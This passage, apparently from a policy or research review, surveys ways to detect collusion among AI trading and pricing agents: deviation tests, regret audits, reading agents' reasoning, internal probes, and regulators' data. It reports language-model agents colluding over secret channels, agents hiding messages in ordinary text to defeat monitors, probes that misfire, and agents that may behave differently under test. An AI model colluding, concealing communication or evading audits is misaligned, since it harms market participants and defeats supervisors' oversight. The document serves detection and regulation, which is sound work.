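An owner who knows about these tests can avoid them. Suppose an agent has ten accounts and uses a different one in each period, so no two ever buy at the same time. A third of unrelated pairs in the example would also share no periods, so no pair would look unusual. Investigators would have to find the connection elsewhere, such as in the source of the accounts' money. Even in an exchange's own records, the number of traders depends on how they are labelled. The London race study counted two trading desks at one firm as competitors unless the researchers grouped them by firm.

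Splitting trades across venues also weakens the evidence. Suppose two linked accounts share eight of their ten buying periods but send half of their orders to a second exchange. If they always choose the same exchange as each other, each exchange sees five purchases per account, four of them in shared periods. About three of the 499,500 pairs would match this closely by chance, so neither exchange could be confident of the link. If the accounts always choose opposite exchanges, neither exchange sees any overlap. In both cases, finding all eight shared periods would require combining the two exchanges' records.

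Analysts could also make the opposite mistake and treat several owners as one. Copies of one language model opened at identical prices in simulations, so independent firms running such copies could look like one trader with many accounts. Ownership records would correct the number of traders, but they would not show whether the copies hold back from competing because of a shared tendency or because each would punish any other that competed harder.

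## Testing the agents themselves

An investigator can test whether agents would punish one that competed harder by making one do so and watching how the others respond. Running this test in a live market would cost somebody money, but an investigator with access to the agents' software can copy it and run the test outside the market, which nobody could do with a human cartel.

Records of past behaviour are a poor substitute for testing the agents. A seller that cares only about today's profit still lowers its price when a rival does, because its most profitable price depends on the rival's. In the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues used, such a seller lowers its price by 29 to 44 per cent of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu told agents running gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, to consider only the current period, which removed any reason to punish a rival for cutting its price. The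 agents' prices still followed each other in the way that Fish and colleagues had treated as consistent with punishment.

The right remedy depends on why prices are high. If a threat of retaliation keeps them high, hiding rivals' past prices from the agents may remove that threat. If the agents have only misjudged their market, their owners need better software, and each owner has a reason to buy it.

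### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu pause a simulated market and copy it, together with every agent's history and notes. In the copy, they replace one agent's next action with a price cut or, in a trading market, a larger order. They then let both versions continue and compare them.

Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81, and in the copy one of them has to charge 1.63. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. The response is 0 if the rival ignores the cut and about 0.4 if it only maximises current profit. Tran and Yu also add up the profit of the seller that cut its price over the period of the cut and the next four to eight periods. They count a response as enforcement if it is stronger than that of a rival maximising only current profit and the cut does not raise that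 total.

Because language models' answers are partly random, Tran and Yu give both copies the same random numbers, so that their answers do not differ by chance when there is no cheating. In a trial with no forced action, the copies gave identical answers 94 to 98 per cent of the time when the researchers ran the model themselves. With a model they reached through OpenAI's service, which does not guarantee repeatable answers, the copies agreed only 23 to 45 per cent of the time. These chance differences make the results for OpenAI's models noisier but do not bias them.

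Besides the deviation test, Tran and Yu's audit includes placebos, which are agents that cannot collude, such as a trader with no informed rival. Results from one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, show why placebos are useful. After training against copies of itself in the Kyle market, the model always placed an order equal to the asset's value. When noise trading varied twice as much as the asset's value, a pair of these traders earned about 15 per cent more than competitors would, close to a cartel's premium of 12.5 per cent. But neither trader responded when the other cheated, and the model placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader.

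Changing the scale of the market can expose such a habit too. As in Kyle's original model, competitors and cartels both scale their orders to the amount of noise trading, but a fixed rule does not adjust. For two traders who each order b per unit of value, with price impact at its competitive level, the position of their orders between the two benchmarks is

4 × (1 − √2 × b / s),

where s is the standard deviation of noise trading divided by that of the asset's value. Competition gives 0 and a cartel gives 1. With b = 1, the result is −1.66 when s is 1 and 1.17 when s is 2. The same habit therefore looks like fierce competition in one market and like a cartel in the other. For sellers, Tran and Yu multiply all prices by ten, which exposes agents that are attached to particular numbers.

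Finally, they check that the test detects agents known to punish. It detected Q-learning sellers, whose response was 1.30, and language-model sellers instructed to answer a price cut with a period of competitive pricing, whose response was 1.72. It failed to detect traders that were instructed to punish but could see only total order flow. Noise set off their punishments so often that they ordered 0.97 per unit of value between them instead of the agreed 0.70, and a forced deviation made no clear difference. Cheating was profitable in that market, so the test correctly indicated that the threat did not deter anyone. But it could not identify traders that were trying to enforce an agreement, and traders on a real exchange often see little more than these did.

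### Equal profits with and without a threat

Tran and Yu trained two copies of Qwen3-0.6B to set prices, each against a different rival. One rival copied whatever price the model had charged in the previous period. The other undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods, unless a costly price war had recently deterred it. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. In both pairs, the sellers charged twice their cost in nearly every period.

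| First training run | Trained against the copier | Trained against the cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Profit compared with competition | 1.50 times | 1.49 times |
| Response to a 10 per cent price cut | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| What the cut earned the seller that made it, in periods of competitive profit | +0.39 | −0.18 |

The model that trained against the copier had learned that its own price cuts lowered its profits, because the copier matched them. It had never faced a cut that it had not started, so it had not learned how to respond to one. The other model had learned to match cuts, because matching was profitable when the cheater then went back to a high price. Nobody had trained it to defend a cartel, but two copies of it could do so. Rival firms that bought the same model could end up running such a cartel without knowing it.

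The threat was unreliable. Tran and Yu trained the model against the cheater nine times, and the copies enforced high prices in four runs, two of them narrowly. In two of the other five, the copies undercut each other down to cost or below. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 14 to 79 per cent. Price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money.

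None of the language models discovered the price war that would have deterred the cheater. In each run, Qwen3-0.6B tried it between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn that it was profitable. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs but needed thirty times as much experience. When Tran and Yu inserted the price war into a tenth of Qwen3-0.6B's answers during training, the model learned to use it in all four runs. In three of them, it mostly limited the price war to situations like those where it had been inserted. These small models may therefore have failed to find harsher punishments because they explore so little, and their failure is weak evidence about larger models.

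In the trading market, by contrast, Q-learning agents cut their orders 86 per cent of the way from the competitive benchmark to the cartel benchmark, but neither reacted when the other cheated, and cheating was profitable. Agents that considered only the current period cut their orders even further, so the threat of punishment cannot explain the restraint. Tran and Yu attribute it to the over-pruning bias. When noise was low, the other agent did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

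Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, but stopped doing so when told to consider only the current period. It reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and the profit results were too noisy to show whether cheating was profitable. Qwen3-32B also followed cuts more closely than a profit-maximiser would, but it did the same when only the current period counted. None of the traders punished unless instructed to, and GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly at the competitive benchmark.

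The test's main limit is that it needs a market and agents that someone can copy. If an agent's owner will not hand it over, Tran and Yu suggest using a replica of its market or comparing forced deviations across similar markets, though the results would be less precise. They also forced deviations of only one period, so their test would miss agents that punish only after longer cheating. The trained models were small, and GPT-5.2 was the only model from a commercial service that they tested for punishment in pricing.

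An agent may also behave differently in a replica than in the original. Hartline and colleagues make this objection to all testing with artificial inputs and cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only under test conditions. A test result also applies only to the version tested. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can make a slightly altered copy of an agent at almost no cost, which raises the question of when the copy counts as a new agent.

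### Whether a seller could have earned more

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses data from an agent's real operation and doesn't require a copy of the agent. It measures regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by charging different prices while everyone else's prices stayed the same. A competitive seller should have little regret once it has learned its market, but a cartel member has more because it passes up the profit from undercutting its partners.

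Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated two Q-learning sellers whose costs were 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer valued each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and bought whichever gave the larger surplus, or nothing if neither was worth its price. In the most profitable competitive outcome, the sellers would have charged 0.50 and 0.55, but after a million rounds they had mostly settled on 0.60 and 0.65.

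If the second seller charges 0.65 and the first charges a price p of no more than 0.65, the share of buyers who choose the first is 0.939 − p. The table compares the first seller's options.

| First seller's price | Share of buyers | Profit at its true cost of 0.10 | Profit if its cost were 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 43.9% | **0.1755** | 0.1097 |
| 0.55 | 38.9% | 0.1749 | 0.1166 |
| 0.60 (charged) | 33.9% | 0.1694 | **0.1186** |
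| 0.65 | 28.9% | 0.1588 | 0.1155 |

At its true cost, the seller would have earned 0.0061 more per round by charging 0.50, which is its regret. If its cost were 0.25, no other price would have been better and its regret would be zero. An auditor who cannot rule out the higher cost has to let the seller pass. The same happened in the simulation, where the sellers also tried other prices and the estimated regret was about 0.012 at the true cost but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if a cost of 0.30 were plausible.

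#### Why one best price is not enough

The simplest measure of regret compares a seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price. Hartline and colleagues show how a cartel can pass that test. Suppose the first seller knows when a buyer values both products at 0.50 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its partner. It earns 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 it would earn with the best single price.

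The audit therefore uses calibrated regret, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller charged. If the seller had charged 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, and kept the discount for the other buyers, it would have earned 0.013 more. Calibrated regret detects this restraint and still lets sellers respond to information the auditor lacks.

Every seller in the market needs auditing. Hartline, Wang and Zhang discuss a case in which a seller with almost no calibrated regret still charges high prices because its rival manipulates it. The rival would fail the audit. If all sellers have almost no calibrated regret, prices cannot stay above the competitive level.

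#### What the auditor needs

The auditor needs from each seller every price it charged, how much it sold at each price, the probabilities with which its software chose among prices, and a plausible range for its cost. The auditor does not need the rivals' prices or the program's code.

To estimate sales at prices the seller rarely charged, the auditor gives those rounds extra weight. If the seller charges 0.50 in 2 per cent of rounds, each sale at 0.50 counts fifty times. For a price the seller never charged, the refined audit assumes that the seller would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did charge. If it charged no lower price, the audit assumes that every buyer would have bought, so a seller cannot pass by avoiding low prices.

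The guarantee behind the audit requires enormous amounts of data. The number of rounds must be at least

2 × ln(2k² / a) × (k × P / r)² × (1 / m + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, r the regret threshold, a the accepted risk of error and m the smallest probability with which the seller uses any of its prices. Take the simulation's 19 prices and highest price of 0.95, a threshold of 0.006 and a 5 per cent risk of error. Even if the seller charged every price at least 1 per cent of the time, the audit would need about 1.8 trillion rounds. At a thousand rounds a second, that is 56 years.

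The formula is a worst-case bound, and in the simulation the estimates were already informative after a million rounds. But the audit adds a margin of error to protect against bad estimates. With a million rounds and these settings, the margin would be about 8. Since no sale could earn more than 0.95, every seller would fail the audit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge the problem and suggest using the method in online markets with very frequent sales.

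#### Restraint without a threat

A regret audit can detect restraint but not the reason for it. The simulated sellers had no memory, like the Q-learning agents of Asker's group, and their prices stayed high because of estimation errors, not threats. A deviation test would find no enforcement among them, but they would fail a regret audit that used the right cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that sellers who are merely bad at setting prices will also fail, but they argue that good pricing programs are easy to obtain, so a firm that wants to make money has no good reason to use a poor one.

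The same calculation works for traders. In the Kyle market, a member of the two-trader cartel orders 0.53 per unit of value and has a regret of 0.033, the extra profit it could earn by cheating. It can account for this regret by claiming to have misjudged the asset's value, much as a producer can exaggerate its costs. If the asset was worth 1 more than expected but the trader says it estimated 0.75, then 0.53 was its best order and the regret disappears. This excuse is believable once, but less so if the trader underestimates every gain and loss by a quarter.

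In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measure regret in teams of language-model agents that are supposed to cooperate, for example in dividing up hospital patients or software tasks. For each agent, they calculate how much more it could have gained by acting differently while the others kept their actions the same. They then subtract a suspected group's average regret from the average for everyone else. If the group's members each fall 1 point short of their best result and the others each fall 3 points short, the group's advantage is 2 points.

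The researchers gave two agents in each team a secret channel, without suggesting that they misuse it, and tested 19 models. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of them. This is weak evidence of collusion, because if the channel made no difference and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would rise in 11 or more about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

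A language model also scored the messages for signs of collusion. Without the instruction, the score rose by at least one point out of five in only two models. The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned to collude but then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

The experiments cost about $2,000 in total. But the auditor has to know what the team is meant to achieve and which agents to suspect. The audit therefore suits a firm checking its own agents better than it suits a market supervisor, because competitors have no common goal to fall short of.

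### Reading what agents write

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator could read it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* ranks this reasoning as the weakest kind of evidence about a trading agent, because it may not match what drove the agent's decision. It gives more weight to order logs, repeated runs, inspection of the model, and records from exchanges or brokers.

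In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) measured the mismatch in nine models that set prices for 300 rounds. They extracted every causal claim from each agent's reasoning, such as the claim that a rival's price affects the agent's sales. They then tested which past figures in the market record helped predict later ones. An agent whose claims agreed with the record scored close to 1. Separately, they compared how often an agent wrote in cooperative or competitive terms with how often it priced above or below its rival's last price.

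The table gives results for five of the models, with Δ again 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the cartel profit.

| Model | Δ, two sellers | Δ, three sellers | Agreement of claims with the record, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

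Accurate reasoning was not associated with competitive prices. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices best but still priced above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, had almost the same score for accuracy as Llama-3.1 8B, the least collusive.

Sonnet, however, wrote openly in cooperative terms and priced accordingly. Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have recognised the coordination from its reasoning. Reading that reasoning would have revealed the most serious case, as long as the reader looked for plans to cooperate rather than false statements.

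The method may also partly explain Sonnet's low score. In one run with three sellers, its reasoning covered all six possible influences of one seller on another, but the price data supported only one. When sellers hold their prices steady, past prices have little variation to explain, so a real influence can be statistically undetectable. Tran and Yu had the same problem with their trained pairs, whose prices rarely changed.

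Agents can also write about threats that they never carry out. In Tran and Yu's pricing sessions, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and the open models in up to 16 per cent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When traders running Qwen3-8B could send one message per period, they proposed acting together in about 80 per cent of their messages. None of them made a threat or responded when another trader cheated.

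Agents can also hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads only their communication can never rule out collusion.

### Looking inside the model

Investigators with access to the model can use a probe, a small program that classifies an agent as colluding or honest from the model's internal activity while the agent writes. Researchers train the probe on examples of both kinds of agent. They usually measure its performance by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen honest agent. A chance of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

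Published collusion probes had scored close to 1. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) gives three reasons to distrust such results. Most of the evidence comes from simulated committees of three to eight agents, which discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In some committees, one or more agents had secret instructions to push the worse option.

The first problem is that if researchers score a committee after the vote, they can identify the colluders from the outcome. A rule based only on votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing beforehand, when a warning would still have been useful.

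A more serious problem is that probes in earlier tests could succeed by detecting the instruction to collude, since every colluder had received one and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. A published probe scored 0.46 and could not distinguish these agents from colluders. Another detector flagged 88 per cent of the colluders but also 85 per cent of the agents that refused. The best new probe scored 1.00 with the instruction in view and 0.61 after the researchers removed it.

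Comparing probes with readers of public messages can also mislead. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's option before the vote, so the messages gave a reader little evidence. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent committees, the best reader caught only 5 per cent of attempts.

Mohsin and Rahman then gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 without the instruction in view, so the model's internal activity contains some trace of the decision. At the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the probe caught 45 per cent of attempts. If one group in a hundred were colluding, as in the earlier screening example, fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

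The probes did much better, scoring 0.995, when the researchers had trained a collusive goal into the model and given it no instruction. They may have partly detected other effects of that training.

The distinction between an instruction and a decision matters in markets because agents can come to collude tacitly without being told to, which leaves no instruction to find. They may not have decided to collude either. Tran and Yu's price-matching sellers had learned only how to respond to a cheater, so a probe for collusive intent might find nothing in them.

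### Choosing a test

The tests differ in the access they need and the mistakes they make.

| Test | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss | What it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation test | Working copies of the agents and their market | About as many model runs as the original sessions | Punishment that noise hides or that only longer cheating sets off | Agents that copy prices for innocent reasons |
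| Regret audit | Each seller's prices, sales, price probabilities and cost range | Very long records, and profit lost on trying poor prices | Restraint that a higher cost or a wrong belief would justify | Sellers that are bad at setting prices |
| Written reasoning | Saved reasoning from each decision | Reading it, usually with another model | Collusion the agent does not describe | Agents that write about threats but never act on them |
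| Internal probe | The model's internal activity, plus labelled examples | Training and running the probe | More than half of attempts, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate | Agents that received an instruction to collude and refused |

The deviation test gives the most direct evidence of enforcement, and it can be inexpensive. Tran and Yu's study, including training, took about 1,000 GPU hours and $245 of OpenAI's services. It is harder to get a faithful copy of a firm's agent and of the market around it.

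A regret audit does not require a copy of the agent, so an investigator could use it first and reserve deviation tests for the agents that fail. This order would also help the investigator choose a remedy. If an agent fails the audit but its rivals don't punish it for cheating, it could earn more immediately by competing harder, and showing its owner the calculation might be enough. If its rivals do punish cheating, the owner would lose money by making only that agent compete harder.

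## Who holds the necessary records, and what supervisors do with them

Different companies hold the programs and records that these tests require. Suppose a customer connects an agent to a brokerage account and tells it to trade options. The AI company that runs the model has the customer's instructions and the agent's written reasoning. The broker knows whose account it is. The exchange has the order, the time it arrived and the orders it competed with. An investigator who wanted to know why the agent held back would need all three records. Order numbers connect the broker's record to the exchange's, but the AI company generally has no duty to store those numbers.

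| Who holds the data | What they have | What they lack | Marker for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Every order that reaches them, including failed ones | Orders on other exchanges, and often the customer behind a broker | In the EU, a flag on orders from algorithms |
| Brokers | The customer's identity and orders | The same customer's accounts at other brokers | Only where customers connect their agents openly |
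| US regulators, through the Consolidated Audit Trail | Orders in listed shares and options, by customer | Futures, crypto tokens and private deals | None |
| EU supervisors, through transaction reports | Completed trades, with buyer and seller | Orders that never became trades, unless they ask the exchange | A code for algorithms inside investment firms |
| Blockchain analysts | Every transfer on a public ledger | The wallets' owners and what they bought | None |
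| Payment firms | Payer, payee, amount and time | Usually, what the seller delivered | Only if the payer declares one |
| AI developers | Instructions, reasoning and actions of agents on their own servers | What other developers' agents did | Their logs show software at work, but outsiders cannot read them |

The developers' logs come closest to explaining an agent's behaviour, but they have a large gap because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private computers. In that case, only the agent's owner has a log.

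### The Consolidated Audit Trail in 2026

The Consolidated Audit Trail combines orders from all American markets for listed shares and options, and its future is uncertain. In April 2026, the SEC opened a comprehensive review with its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) and asked whether to abolish the trail. The trail costs more than $248 million a year, compared with an original estimate of $55.8 million, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that on 20 November the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, which created the trail.

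Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, 29 exchanges and associations would hand the consolidated trail over to the SEC, and Congress would pay for it instead of the industry. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. FINRA (2026), the self-regulatory body for American brokers, had argued in June that a consolidated trail is essential to oversight.

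None of the changes that Legis1 lists would add a marker for AI agents. The trail separates manual orders from electronic ones, but both people and agents place electronic orders.

It also doesn't cover index futures, so if an agent trades them in Chicago and shares in New York, only the share trades appear. Even for shares, investigators can't always connect a customer's order to the "representative order" that a broker sends to the market to fill it. Brokers have until January 2028 to meet some of the requirements for linking the two, according to Learn Laws' *SEC Extends Temporary Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Requirements* (2026). The SEC had already relaxed the rules that require the stages of an order to be linked by the next day, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Relaxes CAT Requirements* reports.

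The November proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the federal standard, so two firms' clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds. This is at least 10,000 times the typical winning margin in the London Stock Exchange races. An exchange's own log can still order the messages it received, but brokers' timestamps could not show which of two agents acted first on different exchanges when the margin is that small.

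The SEC can also request account-level data on large traders. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* gives the thresholds as 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. These thresholds are better suited to finding one powerful trader than many small ones. A thousand agents with different owners could each trade $1 million a day (20,000 shares at $50 each). Together they would trade $1 billion a day without any of them qualifying as a large trader.

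### Markers for algorithms

European supervisors get some information on whether software made a trading decision. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to report their trades by the end of the next working day. If a firm's algorithm made the investment decision or determined how to carry it out, the report must include a code for that algorithm, and the firm must always use the same code for it. An investigator can therefore follow one algorithm through a firm's trades.

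The code does not distinguish a learning agent from a fixed formula. It also covers only algorithms inside the firm. If a customer's own agent sends an order through a broker, the report identifies the customer but not the agent. Customers now use agents this way, for example at Robinhood.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside software's automated access to customers' accounts. This may reduce the number of agents, but it also gives customers a reason to let an agent use their ordinary login. The bank would then record the agent's activity as the customer's.

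### The Bank of England's work on trading agents

British officials have been among the most outspoken about these risks, but they have mostly discussed what agents could do. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding alike to the same trigger could make a stressed market more volatile. Supervisors would then have to ask whether anyone can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

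The Bank has started to study this in simulations. Its Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank, puts agents built on language models into an artificial market as portfolio managers. The researchers want to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many traders buy or sell together. According to Breeden, they can also use the simulations to test remedies, such as adding public policy goals to agents' objectives or stopping trading across a market when faulty models cause a meltdown. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for an AI kill switch in September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

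Herding and collusion need different remedies. A trading halt triggered by wild price swings would not stop the cartel in the Kyle market, because the cartel makes prices steadier. Project Logos could still help with collusion, because its researchers control both the market and the agents, so they could run deviation tests.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has been more direct about collusion. Global Trading summarised his 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, as a warning that AI trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would answer for the results. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude,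 amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

The full committee took a similar position in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. According to Business Quarter, it considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. It also found that agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to react, even if every agent works as its owner intended.

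The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in British markets, asked firms about their use of agents in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter reports these results:

| Use of agents | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within set restrictions | 46% |
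| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover financial services generally, not just trading, and count each firm equally, however much money its agents handle. They are consistent with what traders told the trade publication Risk.net in November, that agentic trading was still a long way off. But collusion can develop without broadly autonomous agents. The Q-learning traders in the simulations could only choose an order size, and most firms would probably describe such a program as acting within set restrictions.

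Officials disagree about how soon to write new rules. Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action is probably unrealistic. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read this as a possible break with years of insisting that existing frameworks were enough. The FCA's *Mills Review* agrees that the danger is moving from harm within one firm towards harm across the system, but warns against rushing to write rules.

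Supervisors' own use of AI is less advanced in market monitoring. The Bank has about 2,000 agents for 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000, according to Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*. These agents serve staff in all departments, so their number doesn't show how well the Bank monitors markets. Breeden said agents could in future help simulate the financial system with a "digital twin". Such a model might predict where coordination would form, but supervisors would need account-level records to check whether it had formed.

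### Why the law fits tacit collusion badly

Even with good records, supervisors may have no offence to charge. American competition law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, usually after some contact. Both allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them.

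Courts have therefore refused to treat similar behaviour as sufficient evidence of collusion. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the European Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint cannot proceed on parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy alone. Prices and order flow from the two-trader Kyle cartel could not meet this standard, because competition explains them just as well.

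Judges have a practical reason for requiring an agreement. They can order firms to stop meeting or exchanging price lists, but they can't sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. This reason is weaker when software sets the price, because a court could order a firm to remove rivals' past prices from its agent's data, or to use a program that passes a regret audit. The court would still need a law prohibiting the agent's behaviour.

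Rules against market abuse have a different gap. American manipulation cases generally depend on proof of intent or recklessness, while EU rules also cover some conduct based on its effect, such as orders that give misleading signals. But members of the Kyle cartel place small, genuine orders, and no rule requires traders to trade more aggressively on what they know.

In Dou's later simulations, the agents drive up a price together and then sell to the investors they have drawn in, which looks much more like manipulation. Intent would still be hard to prove in an American case, because the owners may not have known what their agents had learned. Holding heads of trading responsible for the results, as Hall suggested, would avoid some of this problem. But supervisors would have to define the outcome that managers must prevent, and profits above the competitive level are not illegal in themselves.

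Two American states have recently tightened their laws on pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Under the law, a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, so more cases can reach the stage where firms must hand over their records. New York prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that pools data from several owners.

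These laws deal better with firms that share an algorithm provider than with agents that learn independently. Two trading agents that separately learned to trade less aggressively have no common algorithm and no agreement. Two firms that use copies of one language model might meet California's definition of a common algorithm if the copies use competitors' data. A plaintiff would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion, though, and a firm can choose a popular model without either.

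### Identifiers for agents

An identifier would solve the mildest form of the problem, in which machine trading goes unlabelled. According to Business Quarter, financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom that system represented, and what authority it had. A 2025 decision by India's securities regulator is a partial precedent. It requires orders from small investors' algorithms to carry an identifier from the exchange, which would cover the customers' agents that European reports miss.

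It is less clear what the identifier should identify. The model's name is not enough, because one sentence in a prompt changed the prices that GPT-4 agents charged. Giving each copy its own identifier would produce a huge number of short-lived codes. A more useful identifier would combine a lasting code for the owner with a version number that changes whenever the owner changes the model or its instructions. Investigators could then add up an owner's trades, as account-linking tests try to do, and check whether prices moved after the version changed.

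Identifiers would not show whether the agents collude. Owners could also leave them off, so the duty to require them would have to fall on someone who can refuse service, such as a broker or a payment firm.

Who can impose controls on agents depends on where the agents interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can inspect or stop any of them. If several organisations use a shared platform, its rules can require identifiers and logs, but no member controls the others' agents. The open internet has no central authority, so controls there depend on public infrastructure and collective action. The framework lists the lack of standards for agent identity among the gaps that standards bodies need to fill.

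An exchange belongs to the second setting and most x402 payments to the third. The framework leaves out trade between two consumers' agents, such as the deals in Anthropic's experiment, and cases where people deliberately break agreed rules, though a hidden machine economy could involve both.

### Monitoring whole markets and sharing data

A marketplace could monitor all its agents together instead of approving them one by one. It already has their offers, deals and often their messages, so it would need little new data. The main problem would be false alarms. 100,000 agents form about 5 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly flagged one innocent pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false alarms. If an analyst needed two hours for each, checking them all would take five or six people a year. The marketplace may also have little reason to look, since it often earns a fee on every deal,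 including fake ones.

No marketplace can follow agents that coordinate in one place and trade in another. Mandatory data sharing would deal with this, but it could be expensive. The Consolidated Audit Trail costs more than four times its original estimate, and it covers neither payments nor AI developers' logs.

Privacy would be an even bigger obstacle. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Consolidated Audit Trail Concept Release Elicits Strong Industry Support*, industry groups want to keep personally identifiable information out of the trail and destroy what it has already collected. An agent's instructions can contain far more than a name and an account number, such as its owner's debts, health or plans for a divorce. Most searches for coordination need only a stable code that links one owner's accounts, and that code doesn't have to include a name.

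A cheaper and less intrusive arrangement would leave each record with the company that made it. Developers would store the broker's order number next to the agent's reasoning, keep both for a fixed period, and hand them over only when a supervisor had grounds to investigate a particular trade. However, supervisors could not search the logs for suspicious behaviour they had not already noticed in the trading data.

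Supervisors would also have to keep the data away from competitors. In pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were lower when only one of two agents could see its rival's past prices. Publishing every agent's orders could therefore help a cartel detect cheating. Legis1 reports that Nasdaq and Cboe want all self-regulatory organisations to have equal access to the audit trail. That makes sense for oversight as long as the data do not reach the exchanges' trading customers.

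### Agent markets with built-in auditing

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose building special markets for agents that would collect the evidence from the start. They worry more about capability than collusion. Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, will first appear in a single system that its developer can test. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, it could instead first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

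A group of AI agents can produce a financial report that none of its members could produce alone. One agent directs the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. Businesses have a reason to work this way because cheap specialists are good enough for most tasks, and common communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. If such a group became able to do almost anything, there might be no clear moment when this happened, and people might not recognise it immediately.

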